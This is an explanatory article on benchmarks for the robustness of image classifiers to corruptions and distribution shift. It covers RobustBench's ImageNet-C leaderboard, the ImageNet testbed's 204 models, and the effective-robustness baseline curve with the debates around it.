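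In 2022 the leaderboard showed scores on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC. The best network led the ordinary ResNet-50 by 13.4 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 on ImageNet-3DCC, while AugMix's lead fell from 9.1 points to 6.6, so most of the improvement carried over. The leads may have shrunk partly because the ordinary network did better on ImageNet-3DCC (44.8% against 39.2%), which left less room for improvement. That can't explain why the network trained only on Stylized ImageNet went from 0.3 points ahead of the ordinary network on ImageNet-C to 7 points behind it on ImageNet-3DCC, where it came last of the eight models.

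The leaderboard still ranks models by ImageNet-C. A reader who looks only at the ranks will therefore miss a case like this one.

### Fog and the average over all corruptions

A short example in the README shows how much an average can hide. Croce and colleagues test four networks from the model zoo on 1,000 CIFAR-10-C images with fog at severity 5. One network was trained in the ordinary way. The other three had adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network throughout training and teach it to classify them correctly. The README's table also gives each network's results on clean images and under AutoAttack.

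| Network | Clean images (%) | Under attack (%) | Heavy fog (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 74.4 |
| Engstrom2019Robustness | 87.03 | 49.25 | 38.8 |
| Rice2020Overfitting | 85.34 | 53.42 | 22.0 |
| Carmon2019Unlabeled | 89.69 | 59.53 | 31.1 |

The ordinary network fails completely under attack, but in fog it classifies about twice as many images correctly as the best of the other three. Those three are only 5 to 9 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images, and 36 to 52 points less accurate in fog.

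Croce and colleagues credit Ford and colleagues with first noticing this, and cite *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* for an explanation. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, which helps against noise. But the network then relies more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog alters.

Adversarial training improves average accuracy across the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. On the README's leaderboard, the ordinary network scores 73.5%, one adversarially trained network scores 82.8%, and a related network trained against another kind of attack scores 88.2%. Both adversarially trained networks had extra training data, which accounts for part of their lead. But an adversarially trained network without extra data also beat the ordinary one, scoring 76.4% in the 2021 results.

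Heavy fog hardly affects these averages because it is only one of 75 combinations. A loss of 52 points there lowers the overall score by 0.7 points, and a gain of 1 point on each of the other 74 would more than make up for it. A network with those changes would have a higher average but would be a poor choice for a camera on a foggy road. For known conditions, the results for those conditions are a better guide. The average is more useful to someone who doesn't know what damage to expect, provided that all 75 combinations are about equally likely and important. Croce and colleagues add that the corruptions are artificial and may differ from those a model encounters in use.

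The benefit on CIFAR-10-C doesn't extend to the ImageNet leaderboard either. The only adversarially trained network there scores 36.1%, below the ordinary ResNet-50 even on average. Its standard accuracy is also about 8 points lower.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The README lists the models that are available in the zoo, and the leaderboard on the website contains a few more. In May 2026 these were the README's top six entries for ImageNet corruptions:

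| Rank | Model | Architecture | Standard accuracy (%) | Corruption score (%) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tian2022Deeper_DeiT-B | DeiT Base | 81.38 | 67.55 | April 2022 |
| 2 | Tian2022Deeper_DeiT-S | DeiT Small | 79.76 | 62.91 | April 2022 |
| 3 | NoisyMix, new version | ResNet-50 | 76.90 | 53.28 | February 2022 |
| 4 | *The Many Faces of Robustness* | ResNet-50 | 76.86 | 52.90 | 2021 |
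| 5 | NoisyMix | ResNet-50 | 76.98 | 52.47 | February 2022 |
| 6 | AugMix | ResNet-50 | 77.34 | 49.33 | 2020 |

Almost 10 points separate second place from third. The top two models are transformers, a newer type of network than ResNet-50, and they come from a paper on making transformers more robust to corruptions. The table has no transformer with ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from the paper's method. A fair comparison of training methods has to start at third place, where the ResNet-50s begin. The top three ResNet-50s are within 0.8 points of each other, which is too close to rank them confidently on a sample of 5,000 images.

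No entry in the table is newer than April 2022. Croce and colleagues' corruption tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also end in 2022, while their tables for attacks continue to 2024. The maintainers kept working on the project after the corruption leaderboards stopped growing. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded on 31 August 2025 that the code had last changed on 31 March of that year.

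Better results on ImageNet-C have appeared since. OpenCodePapers lists MAE+DAT, from September 2022, with an mCE of 31.4 and no extra training data. RobustBench's leading model has an mCE of roughly 41, based on its error rate of 32.45% on the corrupted images and AlexNet's of 78.88%. The two mCE figures are only roughly comparable, because MAE+DAT uses a much larger network and its score is self-reported.

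## How the ImageNet testbed ran 204 models on 213 test conditions

RobustBench ranks models only on altered images. Taori and colleagues wanted to know whether models that do well on altered images also do well on new, unaltered ones, so they scored the same models on both. Their testbed is a table with a row for each of 204 models and a column for each of 213 test conditions. A test condition is a set of images together with any change made to them, such as the validation photographs with fog at severity 3. They filled all of the table's 43,452 cells except a few for which they lacked the computing resources.

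### Entries for models and test conditions

A user tests ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2 by typing one command with both names. Each name refers to a registry entry, a short piece of code with everything the program needs.

A model's entry gives its preprocessing, its pixel scaling, the code that loads its weights, and the number of images to process at once. For ResNet-50, the preprocessing is the usual resize and centre crop. The scaling then subtracts an average colour and divides the result by about 0.225.

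The entry lists cropping and scaling separately because the program adds corruptions between the two steps. The corruption code expects pixel values from 0 to 1. ResNet-50's scaling stretches that range more than fourfold, so the same noise added afterwards would be less than a quarter as strong relative to the picture. Contributors must leave scaling out of the preprocessing step, or their model would be tested on weaker noise than the others.

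Some models need more than one pass through a network to classify an image. Randomised smoothing, for example, defends against attacks by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common answer. A contributor can supply code for such a procedure, and the program runs it in place of the usual single pass. The testbed includes nine networks trained with added noise for use with smoothing, which RobustBench would probably exclude because it bans randomness.

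The entry for a test condition names the image folder and the number of images. It can also specify a corruption, an attack, a class subset or a different way of scoring. By default, the program calculates top-1 and top-5 accuracy. For ObjectNet, the entry restricts the model's answers to the 113 classes that the test set shares with ImageNet, and the program automatically applies this restriction to every model.

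### A billion stored predictions

The testbed also stores the models' individual predictions, about a billion in total. Users can browse the results on a website, download them as a single table, or extract every model's class scores for a chosen test condition.

Researchers can use the class scores to calculate measures that Taori and colleagues did not publish, without running any models. For example, a researcher could recalculate accuracy on a smaller set of classes, or check whether two models misclassify the same photographs. Testing on new images still requires running the models.

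The database covers slightly more models than the registry because some models are not available to run. For those, testbed users can analyse only the stored predictions.

### The model groups and the ten missing models

Taori and colleagues divide the models into three groups:

- 78 standard models, trained on the usual ImageNet training set without a particular focus on robustness
- 86 models with a robustness method, such as adversarial training, special changes to the training images or a modified architecture
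- 30 models trained on much more data, such as a billion Instagram images, 300 million images collected by Google, or ImageNet's full set of 21,841 concepts

These counts add up to 194, not 204, probably because the figure of 78 standard models leaves out ten ResNet-50s. The full list of models labels 88 as standard, and exactly ten of those, all ResNet-50s, have no link to an outside source. Eight of the ten were trained for an experiment on the amount of training data, using either a fraction of the images (from a half down to a thirty-second) or only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes. The other two appear to be comparison models trained on the full training set.

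An earlier version of the paper supports this explanation. It listed 196 models in groups of 78, 83 and 25, which also leaves ten unaccounted for. The final version has eight more models, which matches the total of its five BiT networks (trained by Google on the full ImageNet collection) and its three networks trained with DeepAugment. One reviewer complained in published comments that BiT was missing, and later thanked Taori and colleagues for adding it.

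The testbed has fewer methods than models. Of the 86 models with a robustness method, 27 use the same one, a filter that smooths the signals inside a network, applied in three sizes to nine networks. Another 14 are ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues trained on corruptions, 13 of them on one type each, with a random severity for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule forbids training on the test corruptions, but Taori and colleagues wanted to find out whether such training helps with other kinds of shift.

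Some models could reasonably have been labeled differently. Networks trained with AutoAugment, which alters training images by automatically chosen rules, count as standard, but those trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, count as having a robustness method. The labels matter because only standard models determine the baseline curve, which gives the accuracy expected of an ordinary model under distribution shift.

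Apart from the networks they trained themselves, Taori and colleagues could test only models that others had already trained on ImageNet. They knew of no such model trained with distributionally robust optimisation, a way of training for the worst case among similar datasets, so the testbed has no results for it.

### Seven natural shifts

The testbed's main comparison uses seven natural shifts. Four of them come from two collections of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues use each collection in two ways. In the first, the model classifies a single frame from each video, called the anchor frame. In the second, it must also classify up to 20 neighbouring frames that a person would see as similar, and if it gets any frame wrong, the whole set counts as wrong.

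| Shifted test | What the model classifies | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs from all 1,000 classes | validation images |
| ObjectNet | photographs from 113 classes | validation images from those classes |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | 1,109 frames in 30 broad classes | validation images from those classes |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors | 2,530 frames in 24 broad classes | validation images from those classes |
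| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, all frames | each anchor and its neighbours | the anchors alone |
| YTBB-Robust, all frames | each anchor and its neighbours | the anchors alone |
| ImageNet-A | photographs from 200 classes | validation images from those classes |

The video sets are small, so a score near 50% on the 1,109 anchors has a margin of error of about 3 points at 95% confidence, compared with 1 point on ImageNetV2.

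Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch later and analysed them separately. They acknowledge that they tested only a few of the many possible natural shifts, and that none of these measures how well models work for different demographic groups. A reviewer also pointed out that the paper sometimes read as if it covered all natural shifts, although it had no set of night scenes or of photographs taken in bad weather, for example.

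### Synthetic shifts

The synthetic conditions include four adversarial attacks, each adjusting the image in 100 small steps. To save computation, Taori and colleagues ran these attacks on only a tenth of the images for most models. They also tested the models on the repainted photographs in Stylized ImageNet.

All the other synthetic conditions are corruptions. Taori and colleagues count 38 types, but there are only 20, namely the 19 from ImageNet-C (including the four extras) and conversion to greyscale. They ran 18 of these in two versions, one computed in memory and one loaded from the saved ImageNet-C files. They ran glass blur only from the files and greyscale only in memory. A reviewer of their paper recommended that they explain the figure of 38 or leave it out.

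Each severity is a separate column in the results, so the 19 saved corruptions account for 95 test conditions and the 18 recomputed ones for another 90. Together they make up 185 of the 213 conditions, so the total is a poor measure of how varied the tests are.

The average over all corruptions is also hard to compare with other scores, such as RobustBench's average and mCE, because it counts most corruptions twice and includes the four extras.

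### Matching the classes

For ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues measure standard accuracy on the validation images from the same 113 classes. The testbed stores this as a separate test condition and has similar conditions for the other class subsets.

They also redrew their graphs using accuracy on the full validation set, and the overall patterns stayed the same. The size of an accuracy drop still depends on whether the classes match.

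### Matching the JPEG settings

The original ImageNetV2 files used different JPEG settings from ImageNet's. If a model is sensitive to compression, some of its drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 could come from those settings rather than from the photographs themselves.

The testbed includes three selections of ImageNetV2 photographs, each in its original encoding and in one similar to ImageNet's, for a total of six test conditions. Taori and colleagues use the re-encoded copy of the "matched frequency" selection by default. Someone who downloads the original copy may therefore get a slightly different score, even with the same model and code.

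### Corruptions in memory and from saved files

Taori and colleagues ran the corruptions in two versions because Ford and colleagues had found that compression greatly lowered the score of a network trained on noise. Taori and colleagues report that their own tests of ResNet-50s trained on corrupted images confirm that JPEG compression can significantly affect accuracy.

The choice of version can also change a study's conclusions. Taori and colleagues calculated how far each model's accuracy under a corruption was above or below what its standard accuracy predicted, and did the same for ObjectNet. They then measured the correlation between the two results across the non-standard models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

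| Corruption | Correlation with ObjectNet, in memory | Correlation with ObjectNet, saved files |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Saturation | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian blur | −0.07 | 0.40 |
| Defocus blur | −0.04 | 0.39 |
| Gaussian noise | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Zoom blur | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Performance under brightness changes is almost unrelated to performance on ObjectNet in the in-memory results, but moderately related in the results from saved files. Of the 18 corruptions that have both versions, all except zoom blur show a higher correlation with ObjectNet for the saved files.

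JPEG compression may not be the only reason for the difference between the saved and in-memory versions. Taori and colleagues wrote their own faster code for the in-memory corruptions, which may not reproduce the originals exactly. The image sizes can also differ, because the saved files are 224 by 224 pixels and have to be enlarged for networks that take larger images. In memory, the program resizes the photograph for the network before corrupting it, so the image doesn't lose detail by being shrunk to 224 pixels first. To isolate the effect of compression, a tester would have to save the in-memory images as JPEGs and run the same networks on both versions.

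### Two errors corrected in 2021

On 29 July 2021 the maintainers announced a bug that had lowered the recorded accuracies on ordinary validation photographs from ObjectNet's 113 classes by about 1 point. The ObjectNet comparison uses these as the standard accuracy, so the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet had appeared about 1 point too small. Comparisons between models probably changed little, because an error of similar size for every model also moves the baseline curve.

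On 13 August, the scores on YTBB-Robust and its matched validation photographs were corrected to fix a bug that had produced erratic results for certain models. Such a bug is more serious than one that affects all models alike, because it can change their ranking.

The second bug may also have affected the 2020 paper. Taori and colleagues found that standard accuracy explained 83% of the variation between standard models on the YTBB-Robust anchors, compared with at least 95% on the other three sets of single images. They suggested this was because the categories fit ImageNet's poorly and the test set was small. The bug could also have contributed by giving some models faulty scores.

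Both bugs were in the calculation of accuracy, so the maintainers could correct the code and use the saved predictions to update the stored scores for all models together. RobustBench's cropping error took more computation to fix because the networks had received the wrong images and had to run again.

Shared code had also caused the same errors in every model's results for about a year. The 2020 paper and any copy of the results downloaded before August 2021 predate both corrections, so their figures for ObjectNet and YTBB-Robust may differ from those in the current database.

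### A smaller study with controlled training

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues ran a similar study at Google at about the same time, *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They tested 39 models from 12 groups on most of the same natural shifts and on ImageNet-C. They also measured how well the models learned 19 new tasks from 1,000 examples each, including some with medical and satellite images.

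The different robustness tests mostly ranked the models in the same order. The median rank correlation between tests was 0.9, and ordinary ImageNet accuracy alone explained 75.2% of the variation in the scores. To measure what each test added, Djolonga and colleagues trained a simple program to predict a model's group from its scores. Adding a test's scores to ImageNet accuracy improved the predictions only slightly for most tests. The most useful pair was ObjectNet and YouTube-BB, the video collection behind YTBB-Robust, although other pairs did about as well. This suggests that someone who can run only a few tests would learn more from images collected independently of ImageNet than from altered copies of its photographs. The study compared only 39 models, however, and a different selection could change the result.

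Djolonga and colleagues at Google also had more control over training than Taori and colleagues, who mostly used existing models, which can differ in architecture, data and training method at once. The Google group trained two sizes of network on between 1.28 million and 13 million images, for five different lengths of time. On most of the shifted test sets, the larger network made 20 to 30% fewer errors when trained on the most images for the longest time than when trained on the fewest for the shortest. Architecture and method stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the additional data and training time.

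In their third experiment, Djolonga and colleagues ran the models on images of eight sizes, from 64 to 768 pixels. The testbed leaves preprocessing, including image size, to each model's developers. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, most models scored significantly higher at the best size than at the one their developers had recommended. On ImageNet-C, the size used in training was often already the best, since enlarging a saved 224-pixel file adds no information. A low ObjectNet score in the testbed may therefore partly reflect an image size chosen for ordinary ImageNet photographs. However, the best scores overstate practical performance because the researchers chose the size after seeing the test results.

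Natural test sets such as ObjectNet vary several things at once, so it is hard to tell which one causes a mistake. Djolonga and colleagues therefore built SI-Score, a synthetic set of 611,608 images, by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 plain backgrounds. In one part they changed only the object's position, and in the others they changed its size or its rotation. A tester can use the first part to check, for example, whether a network fails more often when a strawberry is near the edge of the picture.

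### Reuse and maintenance

A reviewer of Taori and colleagues' paper described the code as easy to use and extend, and other research has since built on it. In July 2021 the maintainers added many low-accuracy models, including older, simpler kinds such as linear models and random forests, to match *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). That paper examines the relationship between accuracy on ordinary and shifted test sets for several kinds of images. The database now includes models beyond the 204 in the 2020 paper, so anyone who calculates a baseline from it should state which models they included.

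Other researchers have used the testbed's models as a reference group. They calculate the baseline curve from the existing results and run only their new model. They need to test it with the same images, preprocessing rules and class subsets for the comparison to be consistent.

As of a check in November 2024, the testbed's code had last changed on 5 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *ImageNet Testbed*, an index page for the code. The page listed two unresolved issues and seven copies made by other users for their own development, and it showed that the owners had not marked the project as archived. The code requires Python 3.7 and, on graphics processors, version 10.2 of Nvidia's CUDA software, so running a new model may require setting up an old software environment, though using the stored results does not.

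## Effective robustness, a score measured against a baseline

For each natural shift, the testbed lists every model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to explain why accuracy on the shifted set alone is a poor measure of robustness. One model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted test, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate under the shift, but Taori and colleagues call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points rather than 14.

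Comparing drops in accuracy is not enough either, because the usual drop depends on how accurate a model is on the standard test set. On ImageNetV2, an ordinary model with a standard accuracy of 88% would lose about 8.6 points, whereas Recht and colleagues found losses of 11 to 14 points among the less accurate models of 2019. A very accurate model can therefore have a small drop without being unusually robust. To account for this, Taori and colleagues estimate what an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would score on the shifted set, then subtract that estimate from the model's actual score.

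### The baseline curve

The estimate comes only from the testbed's standard models. Each one is a point on a graph, with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. Taori and colleagues draw a straight line through these points after converting both accuracies to another scale, the logit:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The fraction in the brackets is the odds of a correct answer. A model with 76% accuracy gets 76 images right for every 24 it gets wrong, so its odds are about 3.17 and its logit is 1.15. Of the scales they tried, straight lines fit the results best on this one. It also gives more weight to gains at high accuracy, where going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes.

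Suppose the fitted line had a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.6 (both numbers are invented). The expected shifted accuracy of a model at 76% would then take three steps:

1. Convert the standard accuracy: logit(0.76) = 1.15.
2. Apply the line: 1 × 1.15 − 0.6 = 0.55.
3. Convert back to an accuracy: 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.55) = 0.635, or 63.5%.

Along this line, the odds of a correct answer fall by about 45% at every level of accuracy. The expected drop in accuracy is 12.5 percentage points for a model at 76% but only 6.8 for a model at 90%. The line is therefore straight on logit axes but curved on ordinary ones, where it is called the baseline curve and written β.

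A model's effective robustness, ρ, is its actual shifted accuracy minus the value of the baseline curve at its standard accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here f is the model, acc₁ its standard accuracy and acc₂ its shifted accuracy. With the invented line, the two models from the beginning of this section come out as follows:

| | Standard accuracy (%) | Expected under the shift (%) | Actual (%) | ρ (points) |
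|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 | 68.7 | 75 | +6.3 |
| Second model | 90 | 83.2 | 76 | −7.2 |

A model with an effective robustness of zero still loses as much accuracy as an ordinary model. Relative to this baseline, a model with 76% accuracy would need an effective robustness (ρ) of 12.5 to be equally accurate on both sets.

Some researchers define effective robustness differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a study of vision transformers, defines it as shifted accuracy divided by standard accuracy. It notes that the two definitions rank models identically when their standard accuracies are equal but may disagree otherwise. For example, ordinary models at 76% and 90% on the invented line both have a ρ of zero, but their ratios are 84% and 92%. The ratio is higher for the more accurate model, the effect the baseline curve was meant to remove. The study mainly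 compares models with nearly equal standard accuracy, and an appendix recalculates the other comparisons using the difference from a baseline.

### Relative robustness

A model can be above the baseline curve and still be a poor choice. A ResNet-50 in the testbed that was trained on images with defocus blur has a standard accuracy of only 31.9%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is 1.30 points. This is slightly more than the 1.26 points of the largest Instagram-trained network, which has a standard accuracy of 85.4%.

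Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, or τ. It is the change in shifted accuracy when a robustness method turns a model f into a new model f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Adversarial training shows why both measures are needed. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust test that requires a correct answer on every neighbouring frame, adversarially trained ResNet-50s average 4.3 points above the baseline curve. But their relative robustness averages −8.5 points, so the ordinary ResNet-50 still gets more videos right. A useful method has to raise both measures, and Taori and colleagues found no model with large gains in both on their seven main natural shifts.

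### Models above and below the curve

The baseline curve is useful only if standard models lie close to it. The table gives r², the share of the variation among standard models that the fitted line accounts for. The last two columns give the correlation, among the other models, between effective robustness on the natural shift and robustness to corruptions or adversarial attacks.

| Natural shift | r² of the fit | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with attack robustness |
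|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchors | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchors | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

On ImageNetV2 the fit is almost perfect, so a model's standard accuracy almost fully predicts its shifted accuracy. Changing the architecture made models more accurate on both sets but moved them along the curve instead of above it. The later *CNS-Bench* (2025) gives less clear results on architecture. It uses images that change gradually, such as a photograph that gets more and more snow or slowly turns into a cartoon. It attributes part of the advantage of larger models to their higher standard accuracy, as the testbed results would suggest. But VMamba, a newer type of network, did better under these shifts than transformers and convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) with comparable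 ImageNet accuracy.

Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the ImageNetV2 curve had trained on much more data. Taori and colleagues report an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, about 1.5 for several Instagram-trained networks, and 1.1 for EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which used 300 million Google images. EfficientNet-L2 had the highest standard accuracy in the testbed, 88.3%, and lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, so the extra data offset only about an eighth of the expected drop.

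These gains are small compared with the spread of ordinary models, which runs from 0.87 points below the curve to 1.01 above it. They are also inconsistent, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images is 0.23 points below the curve, and all five BiT networks are 0.31 to 1.35 points below it despite their extra data.

Taori and colleagues used their eight ResNet-50s trained on parts of ImageNet to test whether the amount of data mattered in itself. Smaller training sets lowered both standard and shifted accuracy but left the models on the same curve. However, the experiment only made ImageNet smaller, so every network learned from the same kind of photographs. Data from other sources may help because it is more varied, or an effect may appear only beyond ImageNet's size. Djolonga and colleagues used larger datasets and found fewer errors on shifted images, but some or all of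 that improvement could come from higher standard accuracy.

The video frames gave the most encouraging results for robustness methods. On the YTBB-Robust anchors, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images was 5.4 points above the curve and 6.3 points more accurate than its base model. But on ImageNetV2, the same network was 0.21 points below the curve. The video results predate the maintainers' 2021 correction of the YTBB-Robust scores, and the curve's fit on the video frames was the least reliable of the four.

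### Corruption robustness and natural shifts

A correlation of 0.24 means corruption robustness accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. One example is the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through another network with distorted weights.

| | Standard accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under corruptions (%) | ρ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
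|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | 58.29 | −0.08 |

The methods raised accuracy under corruptions by 16.7 points. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, the network's effective robustness was 14.2 points, higher than the 13.3 of a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of those corruptions. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness rose by only 0.69 points. Since standard accuracy had fallen slightly, accuracy on ImageNetV2's new photographs rose by between 0.3 and 0.4 points.

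Even this small gain may not come from the methods. Another ResNet-50 in the testbed, trained without noise as a comparison for networks trained with it, has an effective robustness of 0.31. Two ordinary networks with the same architecture therefore differ by 1.08 points, which is more than the gain with DeepAugment and AugMix.

Averaging over all corruptions could hide a single corruption that predicts natural robustness well, so Taori and colleagues also checked each one individually. They found the highest correlations with ImageNetV2 for brightness (0.56) and saturation (0.55), both on the saved files. ResNet-50s trained on brightness and saturation changes had effective robustness of −0.28 and −0.27, hardly better than the −0.36 of an ordinary comparison network.

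The network trained on saturation lost only 1 point when colours became stronger or weaker, while an ordinary one lost 12, but the two lost 18 and 19 points when they had to classify every neighbouring frame of a video. Gu and colleagues had earlier reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames, but Taori and colleagues found only 0.1 to 0.5. They suggest that the earlier figures were high because more accurate networks do better on both tests. Their videos had also been checked more carefully, with people confirming that the object was visible and correctly labelled in each sequence.

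### The bend in the ImageNet-A plot

On ImageNet-A, scores barely change until models reach ResNet-50's standard accuracy and then rise steeply, so a single straight line does not fit them. Taori and colleagues call this shape a knee. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, the expected result of guessing at random among 200 classes. Among the most accurate models, each additional point of standard accuracy comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

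The bend comes from selecting photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so a ResNet-50 scores near zero. Weaker networks tend to fail on the same photographs and can't score much lower. A stronger network can recognise many of them because the selection wasn't based on its mistakes.

A single line through such points would be too high near the bend and too low at both ends, so the shape of the plot alone would make ResNet-50 and similar models appear fragile and the weakest and strongest models appear robust. Taori and colleagues avoided this by fitting one line to the models below ResNet-50's accuracy and another to those above it. Robustness methods made little difference when measured against these two lines, and corruption robustness had a correlation of only 0.02 with effective robustness on ImageNet-A.

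A test set selected in this way is hard for the models that existed when it was built, but may soon become much easier. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, whose makers also filtered it against existing models. When Swag was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

### Doubts about the fit and the base model

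In the published reviews of Taori and colleagues' paper, one reviewer called it cumbersome to fit a line to so many models and saw no proof that this was the best way to control for accuracy. The reviewer also asked what people should do if the line did not fit a future test set, and whether they should split it as for ImageNet-A. Another reviewer agreed that nobody had shown the fit to be optimal, but answered that it predicted accuracy very well on every set except ImageNet-A, where its failure had revealed something about the selection. This reviewer expected future users to look at their own plots before applying the line, and thought that a test set it did not fit might be especially interesting.

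This is a reasonable answer for researchers with results from many models. Someone with results from only a few cannot tell whether a line fits, so they cannot judge whether an effective robustness of 2 points is unusual.

The first reviewer also asked how the new measures relate to mCE and relative mCE. Relative mCE is the more similar of the two, but it compares models only with AlexNet, whereas the baseline curve shows the usual drop at each level of accuracy.

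Relative robustness depends on a single comparison model, and the reviewer pointed out that the paper did not say how to choose it. For a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the natural choice is an ordinary ResNet-50, although versions of that network differ, as the ImageNet-C scores showed. If the robustness method is itself a new architecture, it has no earlier version to be compared with. Taori and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by reporting relative robustness for ResNet-50 variants.

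### Whether ImageNetV2 is harder by accident

Another reviewer objected to the paper's use of ImageNetV2 as its main example of a natural shift. The reviewer cited *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., May 2020), which argued that subtle effects of the replication process explained nearly all of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2. If so, the drop would be weak evidence of how models handle new photographs.

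Taori and colleagues replied by citing a study by Shankar and colleagues. People in that study classified images from both sets with similar accuracy, so the new photographs are not simply harder to recognise or more often mislabelled. After reading it, the reviewer saw the drop differently but still preferred ObjectNet as the main example because its design differs more from ImageNet's.

The objection matters less for effective robustness than for the size of the drop. If the collection process made ImageNetV2 harder for every model in the same way, the standard models would score lower, which would lower the baseline curve, but the differences between models and the curve would remain.

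### The dispute over ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues published ImageNet-R and DeepAugment three weeks after the deadline for Taori and colleagues' paper. They had read an earlier version of that paper, which reported that synthetic robustness methods helped little on natural shifts. But in their own experiments, combining DeepAugment with AugMix clearly lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions.

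Taori and colleagues then added the new test set and models to their testbed. Their results confirmed that the method helped:

| Model | ρ on ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|
| Best model trained on more data | 29.1 |
| Adversarially trained network with built-in denoising | 22.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 11.2 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 10.2 |
| Best AdvProp network | 7.5 |

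AdvProp training also uses adversarial images. Its best network is last in this table, although its accuracy on ImageNet-R, 57.8%, was the highest of any model trained without extra data. It started from a more accurate architecture, so its baseline was higher. The network with built-in denoising gained 5.7 points over its base model, which makes it a rare case of adversarial training that raises both measures.

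Across all the non-standard models, the correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was only 0.35. It rose to 0.76 when Taori and colleagues left out the adversarially trained models and those trained on more data. Among the remaining methods, such as DeepAugment, models that did well on corruptions also tended to do well on renditions.

The DeepAugment networks had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that synthetic training methods work, or fail, on natural shifts in general. The benefit depends on how the new images differ from the old ones. One reviewer thanked Taori and colleagues for including ImageNet-R even though it complicated their conclusions.

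The 29.1 points for extra data should be interpreted more cautiously, because web collections may already contain renditions. Taori and colleagues asked the creators of the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contained. Several networks trained on 100 million Flickr images or on the full ImageNet collection had effective robustness near or below zero, so more data did not always help here either.

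### Straight lines beyond ImageNet

Another objection was that results on ImageNet might not apply to other images. Miller and colleagues, including several of Taori's co-authors, tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 trained models. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by finding similar training images, and other methods older than neural networks. Instead of the logit, the team used the probit, a similar scale based on the normal distribution.

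| Training images | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after training on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
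| Wildlife photographs only | cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

For CIFAR-10, the old and new methods fell on the same line, as did networks of different sizes, networks stopped early in training, and networks trained on as little as 1% of the data. For the wildlife photographs, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained only on wildlife, so a researcher has to decide which group is the baseline before calculating effective robustness.

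In other cases, standard and shifted accuracy had almost no linear relationship. One dataset contains images of tissue samples from several hospitals, and its shifted test uses a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. A baseline curve means little for this dataset, because two ordinary models with the same standard accuracy can differ by 45 points in shifted accuracy.

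Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. Whether effective robustness is a sensible measure can therefore depend on the corruption. The problem is smaller for ImageNet, as Miller and colleagues found that every corruption gave a closer linear fit on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simplified case with two classes. Each image is a long list of numbers, and the images of each class form a round cloud around a central point. The classifier separates the two clouds with a flat boundary. Its accuracy depends on the ratio of the centres' distance from the boundary to the spread of the clouds, and the probit scale converts accuracy into this ratio.

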